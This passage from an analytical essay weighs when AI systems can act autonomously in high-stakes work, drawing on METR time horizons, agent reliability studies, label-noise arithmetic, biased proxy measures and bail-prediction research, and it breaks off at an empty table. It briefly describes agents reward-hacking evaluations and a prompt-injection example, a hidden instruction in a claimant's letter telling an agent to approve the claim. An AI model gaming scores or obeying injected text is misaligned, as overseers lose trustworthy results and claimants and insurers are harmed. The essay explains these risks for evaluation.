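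Language models can write explanations on request, which changes the criterion that nobody should need a detailed explanation of a decision. The other three criteria, clear feedback, tolerance for error, and a task that does not change quickly, still matter in late 2026. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought the need for tolerance for error would constrain adoption because learning algorithms work statistically and rarely reach perfect accuracy. They added that the best human experts make errors too, so a demand for zero errors would also rule out people. For high-stakes work, the criterion is more useful if it specifies how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

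Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) then applied the criteria to the whole US economy in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*. Crowdsourced workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for 964 occupations. Most occupations included some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few if any consisted entirely of them, which supports judging tasks instead of whole domains. The individual scores deserve less trust. Undertakers, for example, ranked among the five most suitable occupations, at 3.89, but the study covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and social factors that might matter a good deal to bereaved families.

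### Tasks that a system can practise

Clear feedback has become more important since 2017, because developers now train language models partly by having them practise. In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses this to predict which work computers will take over. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor was whether someone could specify a task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that now it is whether someone can verify the result.

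The argument depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Karpathy gives three conditions for this to work:

- **Resettable:** the system can start a new attempt.
- **Efficient:** it can make a great many attempts.
- **Rewardable:** an automated process can score each one.

Repairing software that has good tests meets all three, but treating a patient meets none of them. Nobody can return the patient to the starting point, each attempt takes days or months, and recovery may have little to do with the treatment. High-stakes tasks often can't be reset, because their errors can't be undone. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by training on stored cases, as they do with retinal photographs, or by using a simulator. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell pointed out that computers can simulate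 chess and Go perfectly, but that most real domains have no such simulation.

Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, makes a similar claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but trivial to check, whereas anyone can propose a new diet but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei also observes that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, can make a task easier to check.

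Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wei acknowledges, hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, from November 2026, found that on tasks with checkable answers the best public models succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Results were much worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful,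 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Verifiability is a good guide to what AI will learn quickly, but the size of a task and the background it requires also matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks unaided. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs its models for users, although code is a standard example of checkable work.

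### Why easy training does not make a system safe to use

Karpathy and Wei predicted what AI will be able to do. Someone deciding whether a system should act alone could easily mistake their prediction for a recommendation, but there are several reasons not to treat it as one.

The main problem is that the answer key usually exists only during training. A developer can compare a program's readings of 10,000 stored photographs with known diagnoses. When the program clears a new patient, there is no known diagnosis to compare with, and checking the result would mean having someone read the photograph again. In Sudoku, by contrast, anyone can check a new solution as easily as an old one. Wei's favourite example, Google's AlphaEvolve, has the same advantage. It searches for solutions to problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Its checker examines the answer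 that people will use, so it does not matter whether the method would work on other problems. But a program in a clinic has to work on patients it has never seen.

A score can also fail to measure what the task is meant to achieve. When METR tests agents, reviewers have to look for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score without doing the work as intended. Training on a flawed score can make this behaviour more likely. If the score leaves out a rare type of injury, the training results can look excellent even when the system causes such injuries.

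METR adds that automatically graded tests tend to overstate how well AI systems perform in real work. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. To avoid this overestimate, test designers have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

Evidence is also thin in some of the fields where it would be most useful. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to categories of work in the US labour market. Computing and mathematics dominated, though they account for 7.6% of employment. Legal work made up 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, though people in both fields work mostly on computers. Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers favour tasks whose results are easy to verify. A court or law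 firm considering an autonomous agent will find much less evidence than a software company would.

### The old conditions compared

The table shows how the main conditions from the 1980s apply to three types of system. A "classifier" here is a learned program, such as EyeArt, that sorts inputs into fixed categories.

| Condition in the 1980s | Rule-based expert systems | Learned classifiers | Language-model agents, late 2026 |
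|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine experts exist | Essential, because they supply the rules | Needed to label examples, unless something like a biopsy gives the answer | Less important for building the agent, but often needed to judge its work |
| Experts agree on solutions | Needed, or one expert has the final say | Disagreement puts errors in the labels | Disagreement leaves no agreed way to score the agent |
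| Experts can explain their methods | Essential | Not needed | Not needed, though written instructions help |
| The task needs no trained eye or ear | Needed, unless the user supplies the skill | Not needed; images and sound are a strength | Partly needed; visual perception is a weak point |
| The task needs no common sense | Needed, unless the user supplies it | Still needed, because the program knows only its one task | Mostly gone, with odd lapses |
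| The task takes an expert hours, not weeks | Needed | Best suited to quick judgements | Relaxed for checkable work, which can take a person more than a day |
| The task is narrow | Needed to keep the number of rules manageable | Needed to define inputs and outputs | Not needed to build the agent, but needed to test it |
| The field changes slowly | Needed, or staff must keep rewriting rules | Needed, or developers must keep retraining | Looser, because an agent can look up new facts, but old test results still go out of date |
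| Users can tolerate some errors | Preferred | Essential if nobody checks the results | Essential, and errors can include harmful actions |
| It is easy to tell which cases the system covers | Useful for releasing an incomplete system | Needed for passing difficult cases to a person | Needed, and difficult because the agent will attempt almost anything |

The conditions about getting knowledge into the system have relaxed the most. Those about errors and coverage have become stricter, mainly because the programs of the 1980s only advised a person, while autonomous systems act on their own.

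### Reliability and peak ability

A rule-based program normally gives the same answer each time it gets the same inputs. Language-model agents do not, so it makes sense to measure their reliability, meaning how consistently they succeed across repeated tries and small changes in the case. Most benchmarks measure something closer to peak ability.

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the difference. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they could solve every family. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. Errors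 in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

To find weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The gap between the scores still shows that the best models were able to answer the questions but sometimes did not.

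Even a 97% success rate per step is poor for long jobs. An agent that has to complete 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, finishes without an error only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set required browsing the web and handling files, and the other simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately broken tools. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they used this formula:

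Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at the task.

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in every run or fails in every run, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Full marks for constant failure are reasonable here because people can learn not to give the agent that task, which they can't do if it fails unpredictably.

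Over those 24 months the models became much more capable, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Most coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. The study does not include the newest models, and its airline set contained only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. With those tasks included, the test could not have distinguished a 90% reliable agent from a 99% reliable one.

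The results on confidence matter most for deferral, which means handing a case to a person. The agents' stated confidence has become better calibrated, so when they claim to be 80% sure, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases to defer. An agent that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which 10% are wrong. Deferral needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on the cases the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the web and file tasks, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

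Running a system several times and comparing the answers can reveal some of its errors, but not those it repeats every time. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions about satellite images of changing land, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong all three times on 20. Comparing its answers could reveal the 13, but would reveal none of the 20 if the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

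Rabanser and colleagues conclude that people should demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be a useful assistant, because someone checks its work first. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average. Aviation instead sets its limits by the worst outcomes, and the paper cites a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

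### Time horizons and high-stakes work

METR's 27-hour figure is a time horizon, probably the most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours.

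A 50% chance of success is unacceptable for giving someone insulin, and the length of task an AI can complete shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. The 50% estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

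METR thinks some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly where reliability is critical and results are hard to check. It can't estimate a 99% time horizon, the length of task an AI completes 99% of the time, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

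The time horizon also doesn't identify which tasks an agent will fail. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which tasks it always completes would be much more useful than knowing its average performance to someone choosing what to hand over.

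METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR itself admits very few of the tasks punish mistakes. This limitation matters a lot for high-stakes work, where an agent can't delete a failed attempt and try again. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace much of human office work, since METR has tracked the same kind of measurement over several years and the direction is clear.

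OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap between benchmarks and real work may be. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore succeeded half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours in METR's tests. The two organisations used different tasks and methods, so the comparison is loose. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam makes a broader version of the argument and expects the gap to keep growing. Companies have published such data for only a few months, so it is too early to be confident about that.

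Time horizons are still useful in two ways. An agent that fails half the time on clean tasks much shorter than the job is probably not ready for it. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, so a decision to keep a person in charge may need review within months.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criterion about stable tasks addresses this risk. A learned system generally works well only when new cases resemble the old ones, so developers have to retrain it when the cases change. Whether developers can keep up depends on how fast the task changes compared with how fast new examples arrive. Spam filters succeed even though spammers constantly change their methods, because new email arrives even faster.

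Mistakes in high-stakes tasks often take a long time to discover. If a screening program wrongly clears a patient, the mistake may not come to light until the next appointment a year later, or at all if the patient does not return. The program could get worse for months before enough results came in to show it. Early users may therefore need to collect reference answers by having experts examine a sample of the patients it has cleared.

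A developer can cause a shift without any change in the world by moving a system somewhere new. This is why Eyenuk had to provide clinical evidence before adding a third camera to EyeArt's clearance. A general agent faces more kinds of change, because its websites, databases and tools can all change, and the supplier may replace the underlying model. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled small changes in data formats well, but warn that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They recommend repeating reliability tests over time.

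MYCIN's rules went out of date when new antibiotics appeared, but a doctor could read them and see that a new drug was missing. A classifier given an unfamiliar kind of image may put it in one of its existing categories, and nothing in the result will look unusual.

### Hostile inputs

Prerau worried that office politics might make a project fail, but neither his list nor Waterman's covers users who try to deceive the program. MYCIN's users were doctors who wanted the right antibiotic, whereas spammers study the filter and rewrite their messages until they get through.

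Language-model agents add a new weakness because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them. An agent that handles insurance claims might read a claimant's letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. MYCIN asked fixed questions, so a user could enter false answers but could not give it a new goal.

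Ordinary reliability tests don't measure the danger of deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks from their study and covered only natural variation and accidental faults. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be tolerable when failures happen by chance, but it offers little protection if an attacker can find an input that causes a failure and use it thousands of times.

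How safe it is to leave a task to an autonomous system depends partly on who supplies the input and whether they would gain from an error. A patient having an eye photograph taken has every reason to want a correct result, but people applying for a loan, claiming a benefit or trying to get a post past a moderator may not. Two tasks with the same accuracy in tests and the same harm from each error can therefore differ greatly in safety. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do, for instance by letting it approve only small claims.

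### Unexplained decisions

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell recommended machine learning for tasks where nobody needs a detailed account of how the system reached its decision. They noted that programs could diagnose some cancers as well as expert doctors but were poor at explaining the diagnosis. A large neural network computes its answers from hundreds of millions or more adjusted numbers, which don't correspond to the steps a person would take. People are also bad at explaining how they recognise things, and that alone doesn't make anyone distrust a radiologist.

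Language models will give reasons for almost anything, but those reasons are another output of the same system. They may be accurate, or they may be plausible and have had little to do with the decision. A doctor who disagreed with one of MYCIN's rules had found something that affected its advice, and the builders could change it. With a language model, the doctor can't be sure that the stated reason affected the answer at all.

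Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action when they repeat a task, but in varying order. They point out that this complicates audits, because an investigator who reruns a case may see the agent reach the same result by a different path.

How much an explanation matters depends on what it is for. A loan applicant may need reasons to challenge a refusal, and an engineer may need them to find a fault after an accident. Explanations are less useful for preventing the first harm, because when a system acts alone, nobody reads them until the decision has taken effect.

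## Whether the domain can tell a right answer from a wrong one

Waterman wanted a domain to have genuine experts because the builders of expert systems needed someone to interview. Developers of learned systems can often skip the interviews, but someone still has to judge whether the system's answers are right, and in many domains that person is an expert. If the experts are unreliable, a developer can train a system and a regulator can test it without either finding out how often it is wrong.

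### When experts deserve trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is going on, even if nobody can name them. The expert must also have a real chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which professionals' intuitions went wrong.

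Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first describe how. People who pick shares fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. The hunches came true because the physician was spreading the disease, but the ward's records would have made the physician look like an excellent diagnostician.

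An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task. Researchers who studied physicists tended to admire experts and those who studied clinical psychologists did not, largely because they were studying different kinds of work. His review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

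| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

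Experts did well when they judged things that don't change, repeated the same task often and got feedback. They did badly mostly when they had to predict what people would do. These findings are more than 30 years old, so they are better evidence about kinds of task than about any one profession today. But experts in several of the weak fields decide who goes to jail, who gets a job and who goes to college, which are high-stakes decisions.

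Kahneman and Klein think that experts in most professions are skilled at some tasks and not at others. An auditor, for example, may be skilled with "hard" data such as unpaid invoices but much less so with signs of fraud. Whether experts can recognise a right answer therefore has to be judged for each task, rather than from a profession's general reputation.

### Kinds of ground truth

Developers can avoid relying on experts if they have another way to find the right answer. The table ranks five sources of ground truth from strongest to weakest.

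| Source of the right answer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later physical fact | A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous | Doctors mostly take biopsies of moles that already look suspicious |
| A measured outcome | A court records whether a released defendant came back | Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done |
| A panel's consensus | Specialists judge which antibiotic suits a patient before the laboratory has identified the microbe | The panel may split, or share a mistake |
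| One expert's opinion | A clinician diagnoses mental illness from a personality test | The same expert may answer differently next time |
| A stand-in measure | A program uses medical costs to represent medical need | The measure may drift away from what people care about |

Expert panels can disagree a great deal. The specialists who judged MYCIN rejected an average of 44.5% of the prescriptions written by Stanford's specialists. They split four to four on one case, so a majority vote would not have produced an answer.

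A single expert is worse, partly because people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models contained no knowledge beyond what the clinicians had, but they applied the same weights every time.

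Language models have made grading panels more important because the models write free-form answers with no answer key. If a model drafts a treatment plan or legal advice, someone has to grade each draft, and the grade is only as reliable as the graders' agreement. Using another model as the grader costs less but still doesn't establish which answer is right.

### What faulty labels do to a test

A label is the recorded answer for a case, and the cost of a wrong one is easy to calculate. On a yes-or-no task, suppose that a system is right on a share *a* of cases and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, at random. The system and the label match when both are right or both are wrong, so:

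Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, because its correct answers on the mislabeled cases count as errors. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and a 90% system scores 82%. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between systems. A system that never errs would score 90%, and one that errs once in 1,000 cases would score 89.92%. It would take an enormous test to tell them apart, even though that difference could mean many deaths in high-stakes work.

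If testers know the labels' error rate, *e*, they can work out the system's true accuracy, *a*, from its measured accuracy: *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*). But to know *e*, they need a better source of truth for at least some cases, and they have to assume that the label errors are random.

Wrong labels distort test results more when a condition is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease and 10% of the labels are wrong, the labels will mark about 9 of the sick patients as sick, along with about 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A perfect system would then appear to miss 99 of 108 sick patients, and anyone reading the results would probably reject it.

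In all these examples, the test understates how good the system is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Systematic mistakes in the labels can make a test overstate it instead. Suppose experts consistently overlook one form of a disease, which makes 10% of their labels wrong. A system trained on those labels can learn to overlook it too, and then score 100% on a test marked by the same experts while being right only 90% of the time. A better system that detected the overlooked form would score 90%. The test would rank the two systems in the wrong order, and adding more test cases would only make people more confident in that ranking.

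Adding experts to a panel reduces random errors. If three experts are each independently wrong on 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But adding experts doesn't help with a mistake they all learned from the same textbook. Real panels will make both kinds of error, so testers should check a sample of a panel's labels against a physical fact or a later outcome wherever one exists. Where neither exists, a test can show that a system agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but not that it is safer than they are.

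### Stand-in measures

Stand-in measures are risky because a system can look accurate on them while failing at the real task. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the group above the cut-off would have been 46.5% Black instead of 17.7%.

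The program's developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, so this was a reasonable choice. However, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the barriers poorer patients face in getting to a doctor and less trust between Black patients and the health care system.

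Testing the program's predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem only because they also had data on the patients' actual health.

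They then trained three new programs in the same way, each on a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs that fell in its top 3% | Share of its top 3% who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

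All three targets were reasonable and predicted fairly well, but the Black share of the patients first in line for help was nearly twice as high with one target as with another. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

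The repair was possible because hospitals record illness as well as spending. Other fields may have no better measure to switch to. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that police records show arrests, not crimes, so a program trained to predict who will reoffend is predicting whom the police will arrest. Where the police watch Black people more closely, that error is systematic. Employers have a similar problem measuring job performance. They use sales figures for sales staff, clients' ratings for tutors, or whether a flight attendant stays for a year, and none of these shows whether someone was helpful to colleagues.

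In social science, a measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns validity into questions for people to discuss when deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all. That is the right time to ask, because all later accuracy figures will depend on what the tool is built to predict.

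### How well anyone can predict a person's life

Some outcomes are easy to record but very hard to predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They also provided six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked for predictions for the others. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the household had been evicted, had suffered material hardship, or had a main caregiver who had lost a job or taken part in job training.

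The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, and scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple formula with four inputs (the mother's race, marital status and education, and a related measure of the child or family at age nine) did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the truth.

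*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes* covers only one set of families and one six-year gap. It is also risky to rank its outcomes by predictability. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across outcomes of different frequency, and only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21% that had a layoff. Even so, the predictions of grades were poor.

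AI has improved a great deal since the teams competed in 2017, so a newer model might do better. To help judge how much better, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) split the error into two parts in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Learning error arises when a model has not found the best prediction that the data allow, and better methods or data on more families can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data live different lives, and no model can reduce it without different data.

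To see where the irreducible part of the error came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a stable childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed. Her grades collapsed, and she later dropped out of school. Charles, another child, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because in the term that counted he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Both changes came after the last data the models could use, so more computing power would not have helped the models predict them. The interviews did not produce a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

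Learning error may still have been large, since the teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from. Over a few weeks, there is also less time for a parent to die or a child to move to the basement. The results therefore give more reason to doubt long-range forecasts about individuals, such as whether a child will come to harm over the next several years, than short-range ones.

### Two readings of weak expertise

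Shanteau lists court judges and personnel selectors among the experts who perform poorly, which can count for or against replacing them with AI. If nobody in a field can reliably tell good decisions from bad ones, nobody can check the AI's decisions either. But weak experts are also easy to outperform, provided that someone records the outcomes of decisions.

Wang and colleagues argue against systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail, in fields such as lending, hiring and criminal justice. They found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in all eight cases.

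Several objections concern missing records of right answers. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment data on the applicants it refused. Earlier decisions can also hide risk. One program predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. Using the program to decide who could safely receive less care would have put those patients in danger.

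A system's accuracy in use can also fall well short of what its developer reported. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported that it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Hospitals had used it for years before outside researchers measured its score at 0.63. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows that they avoid these flaws.

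The case for using algorithms is older than machine learning. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas were often wrong, but less often than the clinicians, because they picked up weak signs and used them consistently. Kahneman and Klein therefore expect algorithms to have a large advantage where good predictions are barely possible. They approve of using algorithms for personal loans, but think people should keep supervising them.

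Bail decisions are the best-studied example. A judge in New York City decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. According to a research digest from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, the only legal ground for jailing a defendant before trial in a non-felony case there was the risk that the person would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program to predict that risk and compared it with the judges. Courts record missed court dates directly, unlike reoffending, so the program did not need a substitute measure.

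The outcome is known only for defendants whom a judge released. The program might recommend releasing someone whom the judge jailed, and nobody can see what that person would have done. The judge may have jailed them for saying something alarming in court that is not in the data.

The researchers got around part of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. If everyone in either group went free, between 18 and 28 would miss court, depending on how many of the 10 people the lenient judge jailed would have done so. So between 8 and 18 of the strict judge's 30 jailed defendants would have missed court. That range is wide, but without the lenient judge's cases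 it would be 0 to 30.

Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment and several assumptions about the unseen cases to estimate what the program could achieve. It could cut missed court dates by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. The lower figures assume the worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have failed to appear.

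Judges might have good reasons that the program ignores, such as wanting to be lenient with young people. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) looked for decisions that neither preferences about age, race or the seriousness of the charge nor private information about risk could explain. Of the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% still made systematic mistakes, mainly by treating high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. In a thought experiment, replacing those judges with a statistical rule produced results at least as good as theirs across a range of views about how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

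That finding relies on the assumption that judges' preferences do not depend on anything missing from the records, such as a defendant's family situation. The cases also date from 2008 to 2013, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019. Rambachan and Ludwig present the tools as aids for judges, who would still make the final decision.

The bail research is strong evidence that a program can predict missed court dates better than many judges. It is weaker evidence for letting a program decide, because it is based on the assumption that the response to a high risk is jail. Wang and colleagues argue that a prediction is rarely enough to decide what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because of failing grades or because the family is moving to another city, and extra teaching helps only in the first case. Similarly, some defendants might come to court if they had more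 help getting there, and a ranking by risk does not identify them.

The bail researchers also had unusually good data. Few other fields both record the outcome that matters and assign cases at random to decision-makers who differ in strictness. Some organisations could create the missing evidence. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses to find out whether its refusals were correct. But a child protection agency could not leave a random sample of children in homes it considers dangerous. In a field like that, frequent mistakes by experts don't show that a machine would do better, because testing it would mean taking risks that nobody can allow.

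## What errors cost and whether they can be undone

High stakes count both for and against letting a machine decide alone. If a wrong decision can kill someone, any mistake the machine makes could be terrible, which is a reason to keep a person in charge. But if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, high stakes also make each avoided mistake more valuable, which is a reason to use it. Settling the matter for a particular task requires estimating both how often errors happen and how much harm they do.

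### Comparing expected costs

The simplest comparison uses one formula for both the person and the machine:

Expected cost per case = (error rate × average cost of an error) + cost of handling the case

Suppose a person errs on 4% of cases, each error costs 1,000, and the labour for each case costs 25. A machine errs on 2% of cases and costs 1 per case to run. If its errors also cost 1,000 each, the average total cost per case is 21 for the machine and 65 for the person. If every error costs 10,000 instead, the totals are 201 and 425, so the gap widens. When errors by people and machines cost the same, higher stakes favour whichever makes fewer errors.

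But a machine's errors may do more harm. A person might notice their own mistake at the next step of the job, while a machine's mistake may go unchecked for months. The table uses the same invented figures to show how much this delay matters.

| | Ordinary errors | Rare large loss | Handling | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
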